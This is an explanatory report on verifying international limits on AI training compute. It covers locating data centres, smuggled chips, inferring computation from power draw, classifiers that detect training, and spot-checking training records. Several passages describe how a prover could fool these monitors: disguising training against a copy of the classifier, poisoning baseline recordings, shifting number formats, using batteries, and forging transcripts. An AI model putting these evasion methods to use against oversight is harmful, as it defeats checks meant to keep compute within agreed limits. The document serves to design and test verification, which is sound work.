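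The power figure is more certain than the chip figure, which also requires knowing which type of chips the site uses. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 MW for AI computing, more than Google's site in Omaha. Yet Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate its computing capacity at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's chips lag behind NVIDIA's in performance and efficiency.

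Epoch AI's database of large data centers gives an idea of how much of the world's AI compute outsiders can locate. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes its first 13 sites, all American, which held about 15% of the total. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 the database had more than 60 sites, some still under construction, with capacity equivalent to 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. A determined search could find more than that, because Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. But most of the owners weren't hiding their sites, which made them easier to find.

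Koopmanschap and Barten examined what happens as sites get smaller, and found that cooling equipment is what distinguishes a data centre from above:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a 2,000 m² building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something that fits in a 12-metre container |

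The cut-off of about 10 MW is based largely on one image classifier, which recognised every data centre in its test above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make data centres of any size harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat from a disguised building, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the owner could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put the chips inside a power plant to mask their electricity use.

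Much smaller sites might be detectable in a country that allows monitoring of its electricity grid. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers groups of just 16 H100s. With cooling, each group draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses draw power so steadily. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged over 50 kW, only six typically kept their average load above 90% of their peak. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at an estimated 4,000 sites, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro cut the theft by over 80% after comparing the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded.

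A cheat could hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business instead. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask 16 chips, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting two years would need about 131 such groups. If inspectors visit n of the N possible hosts at random, and k of them conceal chips, then:

P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With N = 235,000 and k = 131, the inspectors reach 95% after about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace-safety agency does around 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP is harder to catch because it needs only 13 groups, so the inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. Parshall's worst case for the inspectors, which allows small groups to be hidden within much larger businesses, raises the figure for 10^26 to about 6,700 visits a year.

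These numbers depend on inspectors never overlooking the chips in a building they visit, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the data from meters and power lines. That assumption is reasonable when a government polices its own companies, but less so when the government is the suspect, since it could alter the grid data before a foreign verifier sees them.

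### How many chips are already missing

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips can escape tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. Indictments and press investigations allege diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI discounted these for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each might sell, and got about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that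 between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate is not fully independent of this one, because it borrows part of its method from the CNAS work. NVIDIA calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is arguably fair for 3% of the world's compute, but even this share matters when the compute limit is a fixed number. If somebody could pool 660,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four days.

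China might declare all of its smuggled chips under a future agreement. The verifier would still have no reliable sales records to check that declaration against.

For their worldwide estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's ownership data, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips untraced. The total itself is uncertain by about that much. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026 because some of Oracle's chips had been counted twice, inflating the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. This accidental error in public data was larger than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

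### What insiders and spies can add

People who build or repair a hidden site know about it regardless of what the register contains. Even a scattered run needs a fair number of such people. By Parshall's estimate, each group of 16 chips needs hands-on work by a technician about once a year, so 131 groups would keep one or two people busy full time. The run would also involve up to 131 hosts, as well as electricians and internet providers who might wonder about the installation.

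Money can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016. An employee of a secret state project would face much worse than a lawsuit, and the state may physically prevent contact with the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that talking to an inspector doesn't draw suspicion. Interviewers can look for inconsistencies between accounts, but Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how well accomplices lie, and that lie-detection technology is open to abuse.

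Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the prover's permission, but other countries will find it hard to check what the agencies claim to have learned. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states can discover the broad outlines of each other's investments in compute and power this way, but not reliably what the chips are computing. The broad outlines may be enough to find an undeclared site. A good tip reduces the search from 235,000 buildings to one, though inspectors still need the right to enter it.

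### Iraq and South Africa

Inspectors in Iraq lacked that right in practice. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly checked the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq did undeclared weapons work in other buildings on the same site and built enrichment facilities elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. That June, they photographed trucks removing enrichment equipment from a base that Iraqi officials had stopped them from entering. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the earlier failure partly to the IAEA's reliance on mechanical checks of individual facilities. The agency has since moved towards assessing everything it knows about a state's nuclear capabilities.

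This lesson applies to chips almost unchanged. Inspectors who count every chip in one hall learn nothing about the hall next door, so an agreement needs to let them visit places that the prover hasn't declared. They would have one disadvantage compared with nuclear inspectors, because uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can detect long afterwards on a cloth wiped over surfaces, while a rack of chips, once removed, leaves only an empty room and its cooling equipment.

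South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the IAEA had to judge whether its declaration of nuclear material was complete. Inspectors used years of operating records from the pilot plant that had enriched the weapons uranium to calculate how much the plant could have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. The first calculations left a discrepancy, but after further work the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. The government helped by giving inspectors access to records, staff and former weapons sites, particularly after it disclosed the weapons programme in 1993.

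A verifier could reconstruct chip production in a similar way, from factories' records of wafers, memory and packaging. Years of detailed logs are hard to forge consistently. Chips are also easier to count than uranium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample with some error (*Deciding whether the unexplained remainder is small enough* covers the statistics). But South Africa made its own weapons uranium at one plant, while most countries buy their chips abroad, often through resellers, so the verifier would also need records from foreign companies. It would also need a prover that wanted to be believed, as South Africa did after giving up its weapons. Even a perfect reconstruction would establish only how many chips the factories had made. Inspectors can still weigh the uranium a plant has produced, but they can't tell from the number of chips in a building how many FLOP those chips performed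 last year.

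## Estimating how much computing the chips did

Baker and colleagues estimate that a busy chip can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. In one hour, a chip in the example fleet could therefore do anywhere from less than 3.6 × 10^16 to about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

Chips often fall short of their peak because they are waiting for data. When a language model processes a prompt, the chip can work on all the words together, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so memory speed becomes the limit and much of the arithmetic hardware sits unused. An inspector with an electricity meter can count the active chip-hours in both cases, but that count doesn't show how many operations the chips performed.

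### Needed operations and repeated ones

Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model mathematically needs, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones.

Chips often repeat calculations during training. In each step, the chip passes data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how the weights should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a step might take 2 units of work forward and 4 backward. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Fetching these from memory can be slower than calculating them again, so the software may discard and recompute them. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chip does 8 units of hardware work for 6 units of model work.

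A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second could do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Suppose it does 1.92 × 10^18, of which the model needs 1.44 × 10^18. Its hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is then 53%, and its model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 40%.

Baker and colleagues propose three ways for a verifier to work out what the chips did from measurements taken outside them.

### Option A: assume the declared work ran efficiently

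The verifier counts the active chip-hours, then converts the declared work into hours as in *Balancing a fleet's capacity against its declared use*:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU)

The declared FLOP must already have passed the tests in *Checking that declared workloads really ran*, which must also catch jobs padded with useless work. The verifier uses high values for the peak rate and MFU to avoid crediting too many hours.

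This can make an honest prover look guilty. Suppose all 100,000 chips spend the whole 90 days on declared training at an MFU of 35%, while the verifier assumes 50%. The fleet did 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken 1.5 × 10^8 chip-hours at 50%, or only 70% of the fleet's hours. The other 30% would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 50%, so the prover fails the test for a limit of 10^26 even though every chip was doing declared work.

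If the verifier assumes an MFU of 35%, a prover who secretly reaches 50% can finish the declared work in 70% of the declared time. The prover can then use the remaining time for a hidden run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the account will show no unexplained hours. On this fleet, each percentage point of difference between the assumed and the real MFU amounts to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the quarter, so a difference of thirteen points is enough for the forbidden run.

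Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier estimate the best MFU achievable in practice, using records of similar jobs on similar clusters or a theoretical model of the workload. The verifier could also help an inefficient prover improve its software. Rival states may dislike giving each other technical help, but they would be giving away only a limited amount, since training at 50% MFU is already common.

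Inference needs its own assumption because its MFU can be much lower, which makes an error of the same number of percentage points matter more. Suppose 30,000 of the chips serve users, and the verifier assumes an MFU of 10%. If the prover finds a way to reach 20%, it can do the same work in half the chip-hours and use the rest for 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training at 50% MFU. A provider may also have good reasons to run below the best achievable MFU, such as giving users quick answers.

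The peak rate is easier to establish, but the verifier may not trust the manufacturer's figure. A manufacturer in the prover's own country could understate what its chips can do, which would make declared work appear to need more hours than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or stripping a sample chip layer by layer and scanning its circuits.

A chip's peak rate also depends on the number format. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but usually faster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the published figures for NVIDIA's A100: 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. If the example fleet's peak of 10^15 is a 16-bit rate, and a hidden run could use a format twice as fast, the run would need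 16% of the fleet's capacity rather than 32%. Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch, but newer chips such as the H100 also handle 8-bit floating-point numbers, which are a more plausible choice. The verifier therefore has to check which format the declared jobs used, and assume that any hidden run used the fastest format that would work.

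### Option B: infer operations from power

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could estimate the hardware operations directly from a power meter:

hardware operations done = power × operations per joule, added up over the period

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × permitted ratio of HFU to MFU

An inefficient prover would no longer fail just for being slow, since a chip that spends half its time waiting does fewer operations, but repeated operations cause problems.

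Suppose the prover declares that the whole fleet trained at an MFU of 40% and repeated every forward pass, doing 8 units of hardware work for every 6 units of model work. The verifier expects 4.1 × 10^26 hardware operations, and the power readings are consistent with that figure. But the prover stored the intermediate results and skipped the repetition. The declared training then took only 6 of every 8 units, which frees a quarter of the operations, or about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, just enough for the forbidden run.

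If the verifier refused to credit any repetition, an honest developer who repeated the forward passes could not fully account for its chips' activity in the same quarter. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio in the agreement, so that developers may not repeat more than the verifier credits. A complete ban on repetition would make training substantially less efficient and would be inconsistent with option A's assumption that training runs at the best possible MFU. Inference normally involves no repetition, so the cap would not make it less efficient.

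Converting power into operations is harder still. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy an A100 used for the same kind of calculation in 60 combinations of number format, number values and memory location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. Most of the difference came from the format, but the values alone changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

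A prover can use this variation to hide undeclared work. If the verifier knows only that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could plausibly have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Declared work at the low end of that range leaves up to 1.09 picojoules per operation for hidden work, and a hidden 8-bit operation uses only about 0.51. Each declared operation can therefore conceal two hidden ones, provided the chip has time to run them. The prover can hide the most work when declared work fills about 42% of the chip's capacity, because less declared work would leave too little spare energy and more would leave too little time.

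In that worst case, the calculated upper limit on hidden work is 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the period using the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations are faster. Kimpson and colleagues also tested the trick on an A100, pairing honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy. The cheating runs did hidden work equal to up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The real worst case on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity, which is too high for a power meter alone to set a useful limit.

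Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it, and the upper limit falls as the verifier learns more. The last column applies these single-chip results to the example fleet, but only as an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues did not extend the calculation to many chips sharing one power supply.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Equivalent on the example fleet |
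|---|---|---|
| The power draw and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by re-running it | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as a realistic language-model calculation | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| The chips were warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

Only the last two rows are below the training limit, and both depend on an assumption about the hidden work, which the verifier cannot observe. The assumption is reasonable in one respect, because the operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, and nobody can train a model by multiplying zeros. But the higher energy figure comes from only two configurations of one model's layer. Re-running the declared work also helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the prover's chips ran at. No deployable method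 can establish this yet, and without it the limit remains at about 1. The energy figures came from the chips' own counters, and a meter on the supply cable would add its own error.

### The menu of options

One energy reading can fit several workloads, each with a different number of operations. Baker and colleagues call this a "menu of options", from which the prover could pick the explanation that suits it.

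Suppose that, with the energy it used, server 1 could have done either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, and server 2 could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover says it ran A on server 1 and B on server 2, producing 100 units of each. In fact it ran B on server 1 and A on server 2, producing 200 units of each. It shows the verifier 100 units of each and hides the rest, and both power readings are consistent with its claim.

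The proposed remedy is to accept only efficient combinations of workloads, meaning those where no other assignment of the same servers would have produced more of one workload without producing less of another. The prover's account fails this test because swapping the two jobs would have doubled the output of both. Honest operators would normally want the more efficient assignment anyway, so the rule should rarely hurt them, but a company that has to serve particular customers from particular servers might need an exception.

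The verifier also has to decide where to put the power meters. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the total includes cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which the verifier must estimate and subtract. Measuring each chip avoids that estimate but requires fitting thousands of devices between chips and their power supplies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions a prototype that adds power measurement to existing hardware. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

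### Option C: match the pattern of each workload

A verifier can also look at how power draw and data traffic change over time. It counts the active chip-hours and credits those that look as they should:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose physical pattern matches a verified workload

This method doesn't require converting anything into FLOP. A slow job accounts for all the hours it took, as long as its pattern matches the expected one. The verifier can learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips of its own, or the prover can derive it from a model of the workload. Baker and colleagues worry that a prover might fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and say that researchers still need to find out whether this works.

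Determining only whether a chip is training a model is less demanding than estimating how much computing it did. Training and inference tend to use power differently. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% headroom below the maximum power rating and inference left about 21%. Training left less because the chips reached their peaks together.

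Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, and recorded them once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models, then built a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time.

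The researchers also spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise, retraining it after each round on the disguises that had worked. In the last round, the attackers could study the classifier itself. One tactic was to run a copy of it and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. These attacks evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. A classifier retrained on other attacks of this kind detected 43% to 87% of the ones it had not seen. It detected at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several chips, although the largest of these tests used only eight chips.

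A prover who controls the chips' software could ignore the classifier and send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings. Kimpson and colleagues say such hardware does not exist yet.

### Measuring from outside the chip

A sensor clamped around the power cable avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put one on a single NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

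Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, such as splitting up the weight update or mixing training with decoy inference. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the others, which caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four. The fourth disguise combined decoy inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught 48–88% of these recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%.

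The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the forbidden run in the example slowed by the same amounts, the smallest loss would raise the share of the fleet's capacity it needs from 32% to about 45%, and the largest would require more than the whole fleet. Even a disguise that works helps the verifier, because a cheat who uses it needs more unexplained hours.

But a classifier that works in one laboratory may fail in another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguises caught every run in which training shared a chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The version not trained on them raised few false alarms on prompts but missed the hardest disguise completely. A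 verifier with only these classifiers could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

### Learning only what is permitted

Scher and Thiergart suggest recording approved work in advance. Inspectors would make the recordings on the prover's own chips and treat any departure from them as suspicious, so they would not have to guess how a cheat might disguise its work.

Kimpson's experiment is the first test of this method with sensors outside the chip. It used 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson trained the detector only on recordings of the chip when it was idle, processing prompts or generating answers. Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, some as short as five seconds, among declared inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It also caught training that ran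 alongside inference and used the chip's spare capacity, although the lowest score in these cases was only just above the alarm threshold.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which was nearly all idle time and included less than half an hour of inference. If the same rate applied to each chip in a fleet of 100,000, a verifier would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour and would need some way to combine or filter them (*Deciding whether the unexplained remainder is small enough* covers error thresholds). An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was AI work, because the detector almost always reacted to non-AI calculations too.

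The method's most serious weakness is the original recording. If inspectors forget to include a permitted workload, repeated alarms will usually reveal the mistake quickly. But a prover who secretly trains during the recording can make the detector miss such training later, without setting off any alarms. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the threshold was enough to completely hide training that used the hardest disguise to detect.

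Inspectors can test the detector by running a training job they know about, but ordinary training is a poor test because the corrupted detector still caught over 99% of it. The test job must resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden run does. Inspectors should also record over several days, since a detector based on a recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector, and a state that could practise against a copy of it might find a better disguise.

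### Looking for training from the main power supply

Fitting a sensor to every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates what can be learned about a whole facility from a single power meter. In a large training run, all the chips calculate, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate.

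The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a technique borrowed from sonar. They divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looked for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next. This detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%.

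All of these recordings were simulated. The training patterns came from a published model of data-centre power, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference patterns themselves and did not check them against a real facility.

They also simulated eight disguises. The most effective was to vary how much data the chips process before each weight update, which breaks up the rhythm. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the verifier would still catch 87% of the runs, but some would remain hidden however long it watched. The disguise makes learning less efficient. In a test on a small model, training with it took 93% more compute to reach the same performance. If the penalty is similar for large models, a cheat who wanted the equivalent of an ordinary 10^26 FLOP run would have to hide about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

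Batteries could be a cheaper way to disguise training because they can smooth out the power draw without slowing the work. Operators may also install them for innocent reasons, since large swings in demand are a problem for the electricity grid. The verifier could place a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, may also draw power in a regular rhythm and cause false alarms.

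Even a perfect detector of this kind would not measure how large a run was. A compute threshold still allows a company to train smaller models or fine-tune existing ones, and the detector would pick up the rhythm of those runs too. To tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, the verifier would need to know how many operations the run involved, and it cannot work that out precisely from the energy total. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that even a verified total of training FLOP would not be enough to prevent covert development, and wants verifiers to collect evidence that identifies each workload.

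## Checking that declared workloads really ran

A prover that declares a training job of 3 × 10^25 FLOP wants the verifier to deduct 2.1 × 10^7 chip-hours, almost a tenth of the example fleet's capacity, from the unexplained remainder. If the job never ran, the prover had all those hours free for something else, and if it ran but needed only half the declared compute, the prover had half of them free. Before deducting anything, the verifier therefore has to check that the job produced the declared result and that producing it took as much compute as the prover claims.

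Re-execution means running part of a declared job again to see whether it gives the recorded result. It works much better for the first check than for the second. Repeating everything would take as much compute as the original work, so the verifier repeats a small random sample and relies on the prover not knowing the sample in advance.

### Commit first, choose later

A training run is a long chain of small updates to the model's weights. Along the way, the prover regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the weights at that moment. The checkpoints, the training data in the order used, the code, the settings and the random seeds make up what Shavit calls a training transcript. Checking a transcript takes four steps:

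1. The prover computes a hash of each record and gives the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, so it works as a commitment. The verifier can't read the record, but the prover can no longer change it unnoticed.
2. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The prover loads the records for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that has no outside connections and that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes.
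4. Starting from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, the cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The verifier learns only whether they match.

For a segment of k updates that starts at update i, the test is:

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

W(i+k) is the checkpoint the prover declared, W′(i+k) is the one the cluster produced, and the bars denote the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for small rounding differences between two honest runs.

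The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to build. The prover must trust it not to leak trade secrets, and the verifier must trust it not to report false matches. Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". In a working draft, Cankaya proposes having several independently made processors repeat the security-critical steps. Each side would rely on the processors it had built itself, so no chip would need to be trusted by both.

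For inference, the verifier picks random prompts from a log instead of pairs of checkpoints. The prover has to keep the prompts and answers until the verifier has chosen. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them for a month adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. The obstacle is privacy, since some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps no data. To limit what is stored, the prover could delete everything after a few days, or the verifier could use the hashes to choose which records to keep. But if the verifier chooses while the work is still going on, the prover may be able to adapt its later work to the choice.

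### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the declared segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen segments are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of picking at least one false segment is therefore:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

To reach a given probability P, the verifier needs:

n ≥ ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

The forbidden run in the example takes 32% of the fleet's capacity. If the prover hides it behind invented jobs and accounts honestly for every other hour, 32% of the segments are false, and 12 checks give a 99% chance of detection. In a fleet of a million chips, the same run takes 3.2% of capacity, and the verifier needs 142 checks for the same chance. The total number of segments has little effect on how many checks are needed, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

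These checks take little compute. If each segment covers an hour on 30,000 chips, repeating 12 of them takes 360,000 chip-hours, or 0.17% of the fleet's capacity for the quarter. A trusted cluster of about 170 similar chips could do that in 90 days if the model fits in the cluster's memory. The 142 checks for the larger fleet would need about 2,000 chips, or 0.2% of that fleet. For comparison, Cankaya thinks governments and companies are more likely to accept a verification system if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

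Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for each check, but the prover would have to store more checkpoints. Shavit expects each checkpoint to take up terabytes. At 2 terabytes each, hourly checkpoints from a 90-day run would take up about 4,300 terabytes, and checkpoints every two minutes would take up about 130,000.

The formula depends on three assumptions. One is that the prover commits to its records before the verifier chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, the prover could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest.

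The segments must also be equal in size. If a prover could put 32% of its chip-hours into one giant segment out of a thousand, f would be 0.1%, and a verifier making 12 checks would find that segment about 1% of the time. The verifier can prevent this by limiting segment size or by sampling segments in proportion to their size.

Finally, every false segment must fail when the cluster repeats it. If it fails only with probability d, the chance of detection drops to 1 − (1 − fd)^n:

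| Fleet | False share of segments | Checks for 99% if all false segments fail | Checks for 99% if half of them fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 32% | 12 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 chips | 3.2% | 142 | 286 |

Doubling the sample is feasible. But more checks won't help if the prover can make false segments that always pass, because d, the chance that a check detects a false segment, is then zero.

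A prover can also combine false declarations with hours that it never has to explain. If the agreement allows 10% of hours to go unexplained, the prover needs to hide only 22% of its capacity behind invented jobs. Only 24% of its declared segments are then false, so the verifier needs 17 checks instead of 12.

### Fake training records

When a segment passes, the verifier knows that the declared code and data turn one checkpoint into the next, but not yet whether the prover originally made the checkpoints that way.

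In 2021, Jia and colleagues came up with the idea of repeating segments to settle disputes over who owns a model, which they called proof of learning. The developer would have a full transcript, while a thief would have only the finished weights and perhaps the training data in no particular order. The verifier would check that the starting weights looked random and then repeat some of the segments. According to Shavit, later papers demonstrated fake transcripts that passed this test.

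Verifying a training transcript is harder in arms control than in an ownership dispute, because the prover really did train the model and can use the true transcript to construct a false one. It may also be willing to use more compute on the fake than it used on the original run. Shavit defined the protocol he needed as one that takes little compute for the verifier to run and a very large amount for the prover to fool, and left finding it as an open problem. He also noted that because the prover has to commit to its transcript first, the verifier can gain an advantage by keeping some of its tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

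Choi and colleagues (2023) worked on a closely related problem that they called proof of training data. They divided it into two requirements. A transcript is faithful if running it produces the declared weights, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced such a transcript without doing the declared training. Repeating segments tests faithfulness. For uniqueness, the verifier needs additional checks. Baker and colleagues collected the known ones in 2025 and added some of their own:

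| How the transcript could be false | Proposed check | Limits of the check |
|---|---|---|
| It joins segments from different runs | Look for sudden jumps in the weights at every checkpoint | Nobody knows exactly how large a normal jump can be |
| It starts from specially chosen weights | Require starting weights that come from a known random seed | A run that continues from an older model can't start at random |
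| It uses data invented or ordered to reach a chosen result | Fix a random data order before training | Some reinforcement learning generates its data during the run |
| It adds or leaves out data | Test whether each checkpoint "remembers" the data it has just seen | Researchers have done few experiments |
| Its code loads finished weights instead of training | Require code with the usual structure of training, and recalculate some updates independently | The verifier still has to inspect the part of the code that defines the model |

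Repeating a random sample of segments isn't enough to catch false joins. If a transcript has 2,160 hourly segments and three false joins, 142 random checks have only an 18% chance of finding at least one. Looking for sudden jumps takes so little compute that the verifier can do it across the whole transcript.

Baker and colleagues report that Choi and colleagues' experiments supported the random starting weights, the random data order and the memory test. In some of these experiments, hardware randomness also caused only small differences compared with the signs of cheating, which matters because the verifier has to tell the two apart. But the defences are still rules of thumb, and nobody has shown that they would stop attacks that researchers haven't thought of.

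Baker and colleagues also suggest that the prover has little compute left for constructing fakes if the verifier has accounted for nearly all of it. This argument is reasonable when only a few declarations are in doubt, but it can't be the starting point because the verifier needs trustworthy declarations before it can account for the compute.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

A cheat can exploit the tolerance ε, and inference has the same problem. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

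The software that runs a language model chooses the order partly according to the batch size, the number of prompts the chip is processing together. The batch size changes from moment to moment with customer traffic. In some models, the other prompts in the batch can also affect which parts of the model handle a given prompt.

Rounding differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times. The software always picked the most likely token, but the runs produced 80 different answers. A prover whose records don't match a rerun can therefore blame rounding.

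Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method for measuring how suspicious a mismatch is. The verifier runs the prompt and the declared answer through the model in a single pass, and works out which token it would have picked at each position given the declared tokens before it. Because the verifier doesn't generate a new answer, one early difference can't invalidate all the later comparisons. A single pass also typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating an answer.

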